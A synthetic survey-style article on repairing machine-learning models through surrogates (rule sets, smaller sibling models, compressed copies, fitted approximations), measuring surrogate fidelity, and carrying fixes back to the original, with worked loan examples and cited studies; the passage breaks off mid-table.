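# Repairing a model's behaviour through a surrogate and carrying the fix back to the original

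## What repairing a model through a surrogate involves

Repairing a model through a surrogate means changing a machine-learning model's behaviour by working on a stand-in for it. The *original model* is the system whose behaviour someone wants to change, usually one already in use. The *surrogate* is a simpler, smaller or compressed model, or a fitted approximation, on which an engineer works out the change, called the *fix*. *Carrying back* the fix means using it to change the original's behaviour.

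An engineer first builds or picks a surrogate and measures its *fidelity*, which is how well a measurement on the surrogate predicts the same measurement on the original for a given set of inputs. The engineer then alters the surrogate until the unwanted behaviour goes away, and finally transfers the fix to the original. Depending on the surrogate, the fix may be an edited rule, a list of parts to switch off, a shift in internal numbers, a set of new parameters or a correction to the outputs.

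In some fields, hardly anyone has worked on carrying a fix from the surrogate back to the original model. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) built *DeforestVis*, a tool that lets analysts edit a set of one-question decision trees that approximate a more complex classifier. To their knowledge, feeding those edits back into the classifier was a "generally unaddressed" problem. That may be true of visual tools of this kind, but researchers working on efficient fine-tuning had already published a method for carrying changes back. They called their surrogate an emulator, and the two literatures have little overlap.

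### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic arranged in layers. Training sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called *weights* or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. Each layer produces a vector of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which change with the input. A language model finally gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a *logit*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

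*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The *weight change* is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so engineers often freeze the model and train a small set of added parameters, called an *adapter*. LoRA, the common kind, adds matrices that are each the product of two thin matrices, so there are few numbers to train. *Distillation* trains one model to reproduce another model's outputs.

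A *steering direction* is a vector that an engineer adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely, without changing the weights. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) finds one in a common way, by running the model on prompts that show the behaviour and on prompts that show its opposite, then taking the average difference between the activations at a chosen layer.

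### Four kinds of surrogate

A *readable stand-in* is a model simple enough for a person to follow, such as a list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a network with most of its connections removed. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes global surrogates, which approximate the original over the whole training set, from local ones, which approximate it only around a single input. In both cases the original still makes the predictions. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022) fitted rules to a classifier's predictions and let users edit the rules. For example, when a lender lowers an age requirement from over 30 to over 26, the user changes the number in the rule. Software wrapped around the classifier then adjusts the applications that fall between the two limits before the classifier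 scores them again, and the classifier's weights never change.

A *smaller sibling* is a smaller model similar in design to the original, often by the same developer. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to follow instructions without fine-tuning it. At every token, they computed the difference between the logits of the 7-billion-parameter version before and after its own fine-tuning, and added that difference to the large model's logits. *Proxy OPD* (2026) improves a newer 8-billion-parameter model with updates found on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The small models can also come from a different family than the large one. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) adjusts an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models.

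A *compressed copy* is the original model with part of it removed. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) divides a model into a small trainable part and a large frozen part, then drops evenly spaced layers from the frozen part. The model's owner sends the trainable part and the compressed frozen part to whoever holds the training data. That person trains the small part and returns it, and the owner inserts it into the full model.

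A *fitted approximation* predicts how the original's output would change if someone altered the original, rather than doing the original's job itself. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat a network as a collection of components, such as the 22,720 filters (small pattern detectors) of an image classifier. For a given image, they switch off random subsets of filters, record how strongly the classifier favours the right answer each time, and fit a linear function with one score per filter. The engineer uses the scores to choose filters that are likely to change the answer when switched off. Carrying the fix back is easy because the engineer zeroes those same filters in the real network. With the other kinds of surrogate, the engineer has to find out what in the original corresponds to the change in the surrogate.

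### Reasons for the detour

Working on a surrogate adds a step that can go wrong, so it needs a reason. In interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally, the reason is usually that nobody can understand the original. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the neurons of ordinary language models activate in patterns that match no human concept. They trained models in which most weights are zero, with only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest. The parts of such a model that carry out a simple task are roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of comparable quality, and they could trace some of these parts by hand.

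Saving money is a separate reason to use a surrogate, and it can conflict with readability. The sparse models of Gao and colleagues are expensive because they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of the same ability. Smaller siblings and compressed copies are cheaper than the original. Xiao and colleagues note that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes 350 gigabytes of memory to store and run, even without training. Their compressed copies cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of up to 5.6.

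Other original models are closed, meaning that the company that owns the model keeps the weights private and sells access to the outputs. Liu and colleagues tested this case on GPT-3.5, where they could see only the top five log probabilities at each token. They still improved its accuracy on questions about recent events by using a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Xiao and colleagues consider a setting in which the model's owner will not share the weights and the data's owner will not share the data either.

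The last reason is that experiments on the original may damage it. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) stress in *Editable Neural Networks* that a network's prediction for one input generally depends on all its weights, so correcting one mistake can create others. They forced an image classifier to give a single image a new label, then measured its error rate on the whole test set. The rate had been 6.3% before the edit, and editing with plain gradient descent shifted it by 3.8 percentage points on average. This is a good argument for caution but a weak one for surrogates, because anyone who has the weights can experiment on a copy. It supports using a surrogate mainly when copying is impossible or each trial on a full-size model costs too much, and then the real obstacle is access or cost.

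### Replacing the original, or editing it directly

An engineer who has repaired a surrogate could put it into service instead of the original. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital analyst who plans to do this because doctors can check and adjust the surrogate's simple rules. This avoids having to carry the fix back, but loses any accuracy advantage the original had. The size of that loss varies a lot by task. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed copy of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The copy answered 24.0% correctly, while the full model with the returned part plugged in reached 28.2%. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the copy scored 92.7% and the full model 93.2%, so a user could reasonably have kept the copy.

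The other alternative is to repair the original directly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists the usual methods, which are cleaning up the training data, choosing better inputs, editing the weights, and steering the activations while the model runs. Where these methods are practical, a surrogate is worth using only if it works better. But direct repairs can also change behaviour that should stay the same. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), adding a single photon to the input cut the share of W-boson events that a classifier recognised from 80% to 54%. Three direct repairs all brought it back to 78% or 79%. One of them kept the classifier's response to real physical changes within 1% of its old value, but fine-tuning reduced that response by 10% and an edit to internal features reduced it by 22%. An engineer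 who finds unwanted changes like these after carrying a fix back from a surrogate should therefore not assume that the transfer caused them.

### The central condition

The method works if fixing the surrogate and carrying the fix back gives the same behaviour as making the fix directly in the original. Xiao and colleagues write this as a comparison between two weight changes. Let Θ be the original's weights, Δ the change that direct fine-tuning would produce, and Δ* the change learned with the compressed copy. The original should perform about as well with weights Θ + Δ* as with Θ + Δ. On OpenBookQA, the 28.2% above came close to the 30.0% from direct fine-tuning, while the untouched model scored 23.0%. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the carried-back change fell short, scoring 19.9% against 26.4% for direct fine-tuning.

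Equal scores are a loose test, since two models can score the same and disagree on many individual questions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a strict version. Let L be a detailed system and H a simple model of it. One translation, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and another, ω, turns changes made to L into changes made to H. The strict condition is

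τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

for every change i that ω covers. An engineer can alter the detailed system, run it and translate the result, or translate the alteration first and run the simple model, and the answers agree.

In their worked example, H is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It tests whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. L is a neural network with two hidden layers of four units that computes the same thing. Suppose the fix makes the circuit treat the last two inputs as always matching. In the network, two units of the first hidden layer correspond to that test, and both equal zero when the inputs match. Holding them at zero carries the fix back, and the network's output then agrees with the altered circuit on every input. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit, so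 no edit to the circuit can single out a fault there. That layer is an *unmodelled remainder*, the part of the original's computation that the surrogate does not represent and that a fix made in the surrogate cannot reach.

Real surrogates meet the condition only approximately, if at all. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses the simple case of using a surrogate to find an input change that would alter a decision, and warns that the same change is not guaranteed to work in the original. Steering directions also have to be translated, because the activations of a small model and a large one have different coordinates. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, fits a linear map between the two before moving a direction across. Transfer can also fail between models of similar size. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026)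 mapped six behaviour directions from one 7-billion-parameter model into another, where four showed no detectable correlation with the behaviour they were meant to track. This may be due as much to the mapping, which matched activations by nearest neighbours, as to the models.

### An invented loan example

In an invented example, with a policy change borrowed from Daly and colleagues, a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. It fits a short list of rules to the network's decisions, and one rule requires applicants to be over 30. The bank wants to lower the limit to 26, so an analyst edits the rule. To carry the fix back to the network, the bank relabels old applications according to the edited rules and fine-tunes the network on the relabelled applications.

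The bank then tests the network on 100 applications. Under the edited rules, 10 decisions should change from refusal to approval and 90 should stay the same.

| | Decision changes | Decision stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix should change it | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Fix should leave it alone | 2 | 88 | 90 |

The *transfer rate* is the share of intended changes that appear in the original model after the fix is carried back, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. A *side effect* is a change in the output for an input the fix was not meant to affect. The side-effect rate here is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. Perhaps the three applicants still refused had short employment records, a factor the network uses but the rules leave out. The two applicants wrongly approved might be 25 and 26, just under the new limit.

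The two rates should be reported separately. After the repair, 95 of the 100 decisions are as the bank wants them, but 90 already were, so the total makes the repair look more effective than it was. Sinitsin and colleagues earlier made the same separation for direct edits. They ask for reliability, meaning that the edit achieves the desired change, and for locality, which they measure as the share of predictions that change on a control set of unrelated inputs. Where the result is a score rather than a set of individual decisions, Liu and colleagues use a measure similar to the transfer rate. They divide the improvement from the carried-back fix by the improvement from tuning the original directly. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this averages 88% over five tests. On arithmetic word problems alone it is 53%, because the score rises from 9.6% to 32.0% while direct tuning reaches 51.8%.

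A small side-effect rate can also produce more mistaken changes than intended ones when the fix concerns rare cases. If the bank had 100,000 applications and the fix should change only 100 of them, the same two rates would give 70 intended changes and 2,220 mistaken ones.

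## Choosing a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

The choice of surrogate depends first on how much access the engineer has to the original. A bank that trained its own classifier can read and change every weight. A company that rents a language model through an *API*, a fixed interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs, may see only the text that the model returns. Some APIs also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens.

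In the table below, each row keeps the options of the rows above it and adds new ones.

| Access to the original | Surrogates this makes possible | Ways to carry the fix back |
|---|---|---|
| Text or labels only | A readable stand-in fitted to the original's answers; any open model that gives similar answers | Change the prompt; adjust inputs before they reach the original; override some outputs |
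| Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | A smaller sibling whose scores can be combined with the original's | Add the change in the small model's logits to the original's scores |
| Activations, which the engineer can read and alter while the model runs | A fitted approximation of what each component does; a smaller sibling whose activations can be mapped to the original's | Switch off components; add a steering direction |
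| Weights | A compressed copy | Insert a weight change or an adapter; fine-tune on relabelled examples |

Access may also be split between two parties, as in the arrangement of Xiao and colleagues, where the model's owner must agree to insert the fix into the original.

Access to log-probabilities is unreliable because companies add and remove it. Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash still did. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of a comparison of language models in *Surrogate Fidelity* because neither exposed log-probabilities. That may not be true of the whole GPT-5 family, since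 a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes receiving them with the models' reasoning switched off. An engineer should test the API before choosing a method that needs log-probabilities.

### Fidelity as agreement on outputs

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same answer. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used this measure in the mid-1990s to test TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. TREPAN sends inputs to the network and fits a tree to the labels it returns, so it needs no access to the weights.

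The tree grows one question at a time, starting where another question could most improve agreement with the network. For each candidate position *n* in the tree, TREPAN computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at that position and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network agree. It expands the position with the highest value. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of examples deep in the tree, because every question divides the data again. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the earlier questions on the path and having the network label them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question.

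Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on four datasets. The trees' agreement with the network ranged from 85.7% on recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) to 95.9% on congressional voting records.

Similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity. On the promoter data, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%, but they disagreed on 14.3% of the examples. The task has two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Given the 3.0-point difference in accuracy, only the network was right on about 8.65% of all examples, and only the tree on about 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all examples, so the tree was right on about 60% of the examples the network got wrong. This is useful if the tree will replace the network, but an engineer who wants to repair the network's mistakes will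 not find most of them in the tree.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured agreement on errors directly. They used a simplified version of TREPAN that fits a decision tree to the network's training data without generating new inputs. On Cars, a dataset about whether a car is acceptable to buyers, the tree matched the network on 95.1% of test cases but on only 38.5% of the network's errors. The second figure is rough because it seems to be based on 5 matches out of 13 errors. The drop was smaller on the other three datasets. On Adult Income, for instance, agreement fell from 94.9% overall to 85.5% on errors. Lal and Mithal explain that test errors often involve patterns the network couldn't learn because the training data had too few examples of them or too much noise. A tree fitted to the same data is unlikely to learn the same mistakes.

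Their own method reads the rules off the network's weights and agrees with the network on every input, but the rule sets are long. A network with only nine hidden neurons produced 12,802 rules on Adult Income, too many to edit usefully by hand. When only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example were kept, they still agreed with the network on 98.2% of its errors. On Cars, the same pruning removed only 19 of 182 rules, but agreement on errors fell to 53.8%.

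### When a high average misleads

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original on 97% of 10,000 inputs and disagrees on the other 300. If the fix concerns 400 of the 10,000 inputs and the disagreements are spread evenly, about 12 fall among the 400. If all 300 fall there, the two models agree on only 100 of the 400, or 25%, and on all 9,600 other inputs.

In general, if the overall agreement on N inputs is F and the fix concerns n of them, agreement on those n could be as low as

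1 − (1 − F) × N / n

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. To guarantee 90% agreement on the 400 inputs, the overall figure would have to be 99.6%. For a fix that concerns 300 inputs or fewer, an overall figure of 97% guarantees nothing.

Real disagreements are rarely this concentrated, but they are still uneven. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared surrogates with their originals separately for different groups of people. The gap between a group's agreement and the average ranged from 0 to 13.5 percentage points. The group with the lowest agreement was not always the minority, so an engineer cannot safely guess where a surrogate will be weakest. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the largest gap between any group's fidelity and the average, which would have exposed the problem in the example above.

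In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) give each rule its own fidelity, measured only on the inputs that the rule covers. This suits a repair made by editing a rule, but the engineer should measure agreement on the inputs that the edited rule will cover. In the loan example, the repair affects applicants between the old and new age limits. The old rule, which approves people over 30, does not cover these applicants, so its fidelity could be perfect even if the surrogate is wrong about every one of them.

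A stricter standard allows no known disagreements. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, require a surrogate to match the original on every recorded observation, and they revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. They make no claims about untested inputs. They also assume that the original stays fixed, which is reasonable for explaining a model but fails once someone repairs it. Some recorded answers are then out of date, and a perfect match with the old record does not show that the surrogate predicted the new behaviour.

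### Measuring responses to changes

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured something more relevant to repair. They wanted to know when researchers can study an open model, whose weights are public, and draw conclusions about a closed one. They compared all 55 pairs of eleven language models. The models were four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five themselves, with full access to the internals, and reached the other six through APIs.

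The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages that each come with a true-or-false question. For each prompt *x*, the researchers computed the model's *log-odds*,

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x)

which is positive when the model leans towards "true" and grows with its confidence. An API that returns log-probabilities for both answers is enough to compute this. They then deleted one sentence at a time, including sentences in the instructions and the question itself, and ran the model again. The *attribution* of sentence *i* is the resulting change:

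Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

In a hypothetical case, two models might both give log-odds of 3 for "true". Deleting the second sentence lowers the first model's log-odds to 0 and the second model's to 2.8. The sentence's attributions are therefore 3 and 0.2, so the models give the same answer, but only the first relies heavily on that sentence.

With S for the surrogate and T for the original (the "target"), the first two measures are

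- prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)
- attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

where r² is the squared correlation over all prompts or all deletions. It is 0 when the two sets of numbers have no linear relation and 1 when a straight-line formula turns one into the other.

*Mechanistic fidelity* compares what happens inside the two models. Let z be the activations of the last layer, and v the direction in activation space that separates "true" from "false". The log-odds equal the dot product z · v. If a deletion shifts the activations by Δz, then

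Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v)

A deletion can therefore have a large effect because it moves the activations a long way or because it moves them in the direction that decides the answer. Chlenski and colleagues compare these two factors separately and add a comparison of *attention*, the weights that a language model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. With α for the attention that each sentence receives, the measures are

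- magnitude fidelity = r²(‖Δz_S‖, ‖Δz_T‖)
- alignment fidelity = r²(cos(Δz_S, v_S), cos(Δz_T, v_T))
- attention fidelity = r²(α_S, α_T)

Finally, *cross-level fidelity*, r²(α_S, Δℓ_T), measures how well the surrogate's internals predict the original's responses. It requires internal access only to the surrogate.

| Measure | Pairs compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | All 55 pairs | 0.718 |
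| Attribution | All 55 pairs | 0.451 |
| Attention | 10 pairs of open models | 0.904 |
| Magnitude | 10 pairs of open models | 0.843 |
| Alignment | 10 pairs of open models | 0.201 |
| Cross-level, from attention | An open surrogate with each other model | 0.002 |

Models that give similar answers often depend on different sentences to reach them. Internal similarity can also mislead. The open models attend to much the same sentences, yet one model's attention barely predicts how another's answer will change. This is partly because attention scores are never negative, while a sentence can push the answer either way. When the researchers considered only the size of the effect, attention explained about 0.20 of it. The size of the shift in the surrogate's activations explained more, at 0.425 of the size of the effect for sentences in the passage.

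Random variation between runs does not account for the low attribution fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and calculated that even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913. Some of the 0.451 arises because deleting the question pushes every model away from its answer. With passage sentences alone, the median was 0.404. It fell to 0.017 when the researchers shuffled the attributions among comparable sentences, so the models depend on some of the same content. Deleting single words instead of sentences gave only 0.168.

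For someone choosing a smaller sibling, the spread between pairs matters more than the medians. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, versions 3.1 and 3.3, reached 0.956 on predictions and 0.826 on attributions, while the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. Belonging to the same family helped little. Median attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them, and prediction fidelity was slightly higher across families. Prediction fidelity is still a useful first filter, because ranking the 55 pairs by it gives nearly the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

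### Agreement on the right answer

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes partly from pooling two kinds of question. Capable models mostly give positive log-odds when the right answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". Two models that sort questions into the same two groups will therefore have highly correlated log-odds, even if their confidence within each group is unrelated. Attributions are differences between two runs on nearly the same prompt, so this offset between the groups cancels out.

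Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation within each group.

| Prompts included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within a group the gap narrows or disappears, and on questions that both models answer correctly it reverses. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because keeping only correct answers restricts the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. The results weaken the simple claim that predictions carry over between models better than the reasons for them. Output agreement also looks like weaker evidence, since most of the 0.718 comes from the models agreeing on which answer is right.

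The researchers checked how often Qwen 2.5-14B and a closed model had the same most influential sentence in the passage. On the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on one sentence, it matched GPT-4o 82% of the time, against 47% on the rest. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question scored 63% on that third. But a repair usually concerns wrong answers, and when the closed model was wrong, the match depended on whether Qwen was wrong in the same way. Across the six closed models, Qwen matched 66–80% of the time within that third if it had made the same mistake, but only 40–49% if it had answered correctly. A surrogate without the fault, like the tree that missed most of the network's errors on Cars, is a poor guide to what causes it.

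### Limits of the evidence

In all of these tests, a model chooses from a few fixed answers. Many repairs to language models target problems in open-ended writing, such as a rude tone or invented facts, which no single pair of tokens can capture. Deleting a sentence can also produce a prompt unlike those a model normally receives, so part of the model's response may be due to the prompt being unusual.

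Fidelity also varies by task. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, median fidelity was 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions. Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings, but those figures are pooled and have the same weakness as the BoolQ result.

Fidelity is also harder to measure for closed models because some log-probabilities are missing. When a model is nearly certain of one answer, the other can drop off the short list that the API returns. For BoolQ, Chlenski and colleagues excluded these cases, which typically removed a quarter of the deletions for pairs involving GPT-4.1. Filling the gaps with extreme values instead lowered the median attribution fidelity between open and closed models from 0.404 to 0.165. They attribute the drop to the filled-in values, which seems right, because pairs of open models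 have no gaps and score 0.399. Fidelity is still unknown for the excluded cases, where the closed models were most confident.

### What a repair needs from a surrogate

The surrogate has to predict how the original will respond to a fix. Let S(x) and T(x) be the outputs of the surrogate and the original before the fix, and S′(x) and T′(x) their outputs after it. Output agreement compares S(x) with T(x), but a repair requires S′(x) − S(x) to predict T′(x) − T(x). Two models can agree on every input tested before the fix and still respond differently to the fix. This is an inference from the work of Chlenski and colleagues, who changed the models' inputs, not their weights.

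In their experiment closest to a repair, the researchers took 400 items from ANLI, a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, and replaced the standard instructions with ten alternatives written by an automatic prompt optimiser. The new instructions made the models' outputs more alike, raising average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts they caused in different models had little in common, with an average r² of 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the most similar outputs of any group, at 0.840, yet the r² between their shifts was only 0.095. The researchers also optimised instructions for each model separately and gave them to the other models. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, so these prompts generally did not work as fixes for other models.

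Low output agreement does not rule out a surrogate either, so an engineer who screens only by agreement might reject one that would have worked. For example, Liu and colleagues' logit correction can work even when the small model's answers are much worse than the large model's, as long as fine-tuning moves the small model's answers in a useful direction.

A better check is to make a small change to both models, of the same kind as the planned fix, and compare their responses. Chlenski and colleagues similarly advise choosing an intervention that matches the behaviour being studied. If the fix will switch off components, the engineer can switch off a few in each model and see whether the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the original. If the fix is a steering direction, the trial also tests the linear map between the two models' activations. The trial inputs should include cases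 where the original misbehaves and related cases where it does not, because surrogates that match the original in training can diverge from it on new inputs.

With a text-only API, the engineer can run this check only by changing the prompt or the input. The effect of a change is also harder to detect. In the invented case above, deleting a sentence lowered one model's log-odds from 3 to 2.8, but an engineer who saw only the word "true" both times would have recorded no effect.

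## Editing rules or a decision tree that stands in for the model

A person can edit a readable set of rules or a decision tree without knowing anything about neural networks. Carrying the edit back to the original model is harder, because the model may contain no single number that corresponds to, say, an age limit in a rule.

Few methods try to repair a model by editing rules or a decision tree that stands in for it. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, list three in which users edit rules. Two of these leave the model unchanged and correct its behaviour from outside, and the third changes the training data. A more recent method builds a new network from an edited decision tree.

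### Fitting the rules or the tree

As with TREPAN, the surrogate learns from the original model's predictions instead of the true labels. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) fit a tree to a neural network this way using CART, an algorithm that repeatedly picks the question that best separates the predictions. They choose the tree depth that gives the most agreement with the network. Their trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of inputs.

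Daly and colleagues use an algorithm called Boolean Rules via Column Generation, which produces one set of rules for each possible answer. Each condition in a rule consists of an attribute, a comparison and a value, such as "age > 30". Conditions joined by "and" form a *clause*.

Two sets of rules can contradict each other. One of Daly and colleagues' examples predicts whether a bank's customer will open a savings deposit after a phone call. A clause for "yes" requires a call of more than 280 seconds and an employment indicator of −3 or lower. A clause for "no" requires a call of at most 368 seconds and a previous marketing campaign that did not succeed with the customer. A 300-second call can satisfy both. They assume that such conflicts do not arise, but anyone who edits a clause should check for them. In *FROTE*, Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) suggest excluding the overlap from both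 rules, writing a separate rule for it, or asking the experts to agree.

The length of each rule matters, as well as the number of rules. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues note that users of an earlier tool by Yuan and colleagues almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time.

### An overlay around the unchanged model

Daly and colleagues call the software that they wrap around the original an *overlay*. For each edit, it stores the old rule, the new rule and a *transformation*, which is a procedure for altering inputs. Let e be the old clause, e′ the new one and t the transformation. If the user changes the conditions but keeps the rule's answer, t has to satisfy

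e′(x) = 1 exactly when e(t(x)) = 1

where 1 means that the input meets every condition in the clause. An input that meets the new clause therefore receives values that meet the old one, and the original can treat it accordingly.

Suppose the old rule approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and the user lowers the age limit to 26. A 28-year-old applicant earns 60,000 and has a master's degree.

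1. The original scores the application as submitted and refuses it.
2. The overlay finds that the applicant meets the new clause, so the wanted answer is approval.
3. Because the two answers differ, the overlay changes the age to 31, one year past the old limit, and leaves the other attributes alone.
4. The original scores the altered application. If it approves, the overlay returns the approval.

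If the original still refuses, an overlay with a *soft constraint* returns the refusal, on the assumption that something other than age caused it, such as a short employment record. With a *hard constraint*, the overlay returns the rule's answer regardless of the original's output. Teso and colleagues include "always honoring feedback" among the principles for interactive tools, and the soft setting sometimes violates this principle. But a soft constraint keeps the original's use of attributes that the rule leaves out, which is often the reason for using a complex model.

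When the user tightens a limit, the transformation works the other way. If the limit rises from 26 to 30, the original model scores a 28-year-old as if they were 25. If the user replaces "master's degree" with "doctorate", the original model scores someone with a doctorate as if they had a master's.

The method assumes that the original has the same limit as the surrogate, which is only approximately true. The original might approve people like this applicant only from age 33. Changing the age to 31 would then have no effect, and the result under a soft constraint would wrongly suggest that age was not the problem. As a possible remedy, Daly and colleagues mention searching for the smallest change to an attribute that flips the original's answer.

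They tested the overlay on four public datasets, with logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) as the original model. They simulated users instead of recruiting people, using rules fitted to the whole dataset, including the 20% held back for testing. Real users would not have that information, so the reported gains in accuracy are probably too high.

In the first experiment, they trained the classifier on 20% of the data and retrained it as each further 20% arrived. The overlay with soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than the overlay with hard constraints. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where a short set of rules can recognise winning boards nearly perfectly.

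They then stopped retraining the classifier inside the overlay and compared the overlay with a classifier that they kept retraining. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, the overlay performed only slightly worse without retraining. On tic-tac-toe, the retrained classifier overtook the overlay after one round.

The last experiment started with a classifier trained on only 2% of the data and compared both kinds of constraint with *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses informative examples for a person to label and then retrains the model. Hard constraints overtook active learning, but soft constraints soon fell behind it, because a transformation helps only if the original model already treats the new values differently. If the classifier never learned an age limit near 30, changing an applicant's age from 28 to 31 has no effect. Daly and colleagues therefore recommend the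 overlay for adjusting rules that the model already roughly follows. They add that a widening gap between the soft and hard results could be a signal to retrain.

### New training data from the edited rules

Alkan and colleagues, including Daly and others from the overlay work, apply the edits to the model itself. Their method, FROTE, turns the edited rules into training examples and retrains the model. It needs the original training data and a way to run the training algorithm, but not access to the algorithm's internals.

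Relabelling old applications, as in the invented loan example, may not be enough. A bank that has always refused people under 30 may have few applications from 28-year-olds, so FROTE also creates new ones.

1. If the owner of the data permits it, FROTE relabels the existing examples that the edited rule covers.
2. It collects the covered examples. If there are fewer than six, it temporarily drops conditions from the rule until there are enough, starting with the condition whose removal brings in the most examples.
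3. It picks one of these examples and one of its five nearest neighbours, and creates a new example between them. It adjusts the new example to meet every condition of the full rule and labels it with the rule's answer.
4. It adds a batch of new examples, retrains the model and measures the result. If the result is better, it keeps the batch, and otherwise it discards it.

In the experiments, FROTE repeated the last two steps up to 200 times, or until the new examples equalled half the size of the starting dataset. For numerical attributes, the value in the new example is

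a + r(b − a)

where a and b are the values in the two existing examples and r is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one applicant is 28 and earns 60,000, and another is 30 and earns 80,000. If r is 0.25, the invented applicant is 28.5 and earns 65,000. For categories such as marital status, FROTE uses the commonest value among the neighbours.

The measure in step 4 averages the model's agreement with the edited rules on inputs they cover and its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on all other inputs. These resemble the transfer rate and the side-effect rate, but agreement with the rules also counts applicants whom the original model already treated correctly, and an F1 score can stay level while new errors replace old ones.

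Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight datasets with three training algorithms. To imitate user edits, they took rules fitted to a model and randomly reversed comparisons, changed values and added conditions. The new examples helped most when the edited rules covered none of the training data. They also helped logistic regression more than the two methods based on decision trees. On a wine-quality dataset, agreement with the rules rose by an average of 35 percentage points for logistic regression, while F1 on data the rules didn't cover fell by 0.023. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreement rose by only 2 points. The results varied widely between runs, and Alkan and colleagues warn that beyond some number of new examples, the loss of accuracy elsewhere outweighs the gain.

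They also compared FROTE with the overlay on three datasets. The table gives the average change in a score that combines agreement with the rules, on the inputs the rules cover, and F1 on the other inputs, each weighted by its share of the test inputs. LightGBM is another method that combines many trees.

| Dataset | Training algorithm | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
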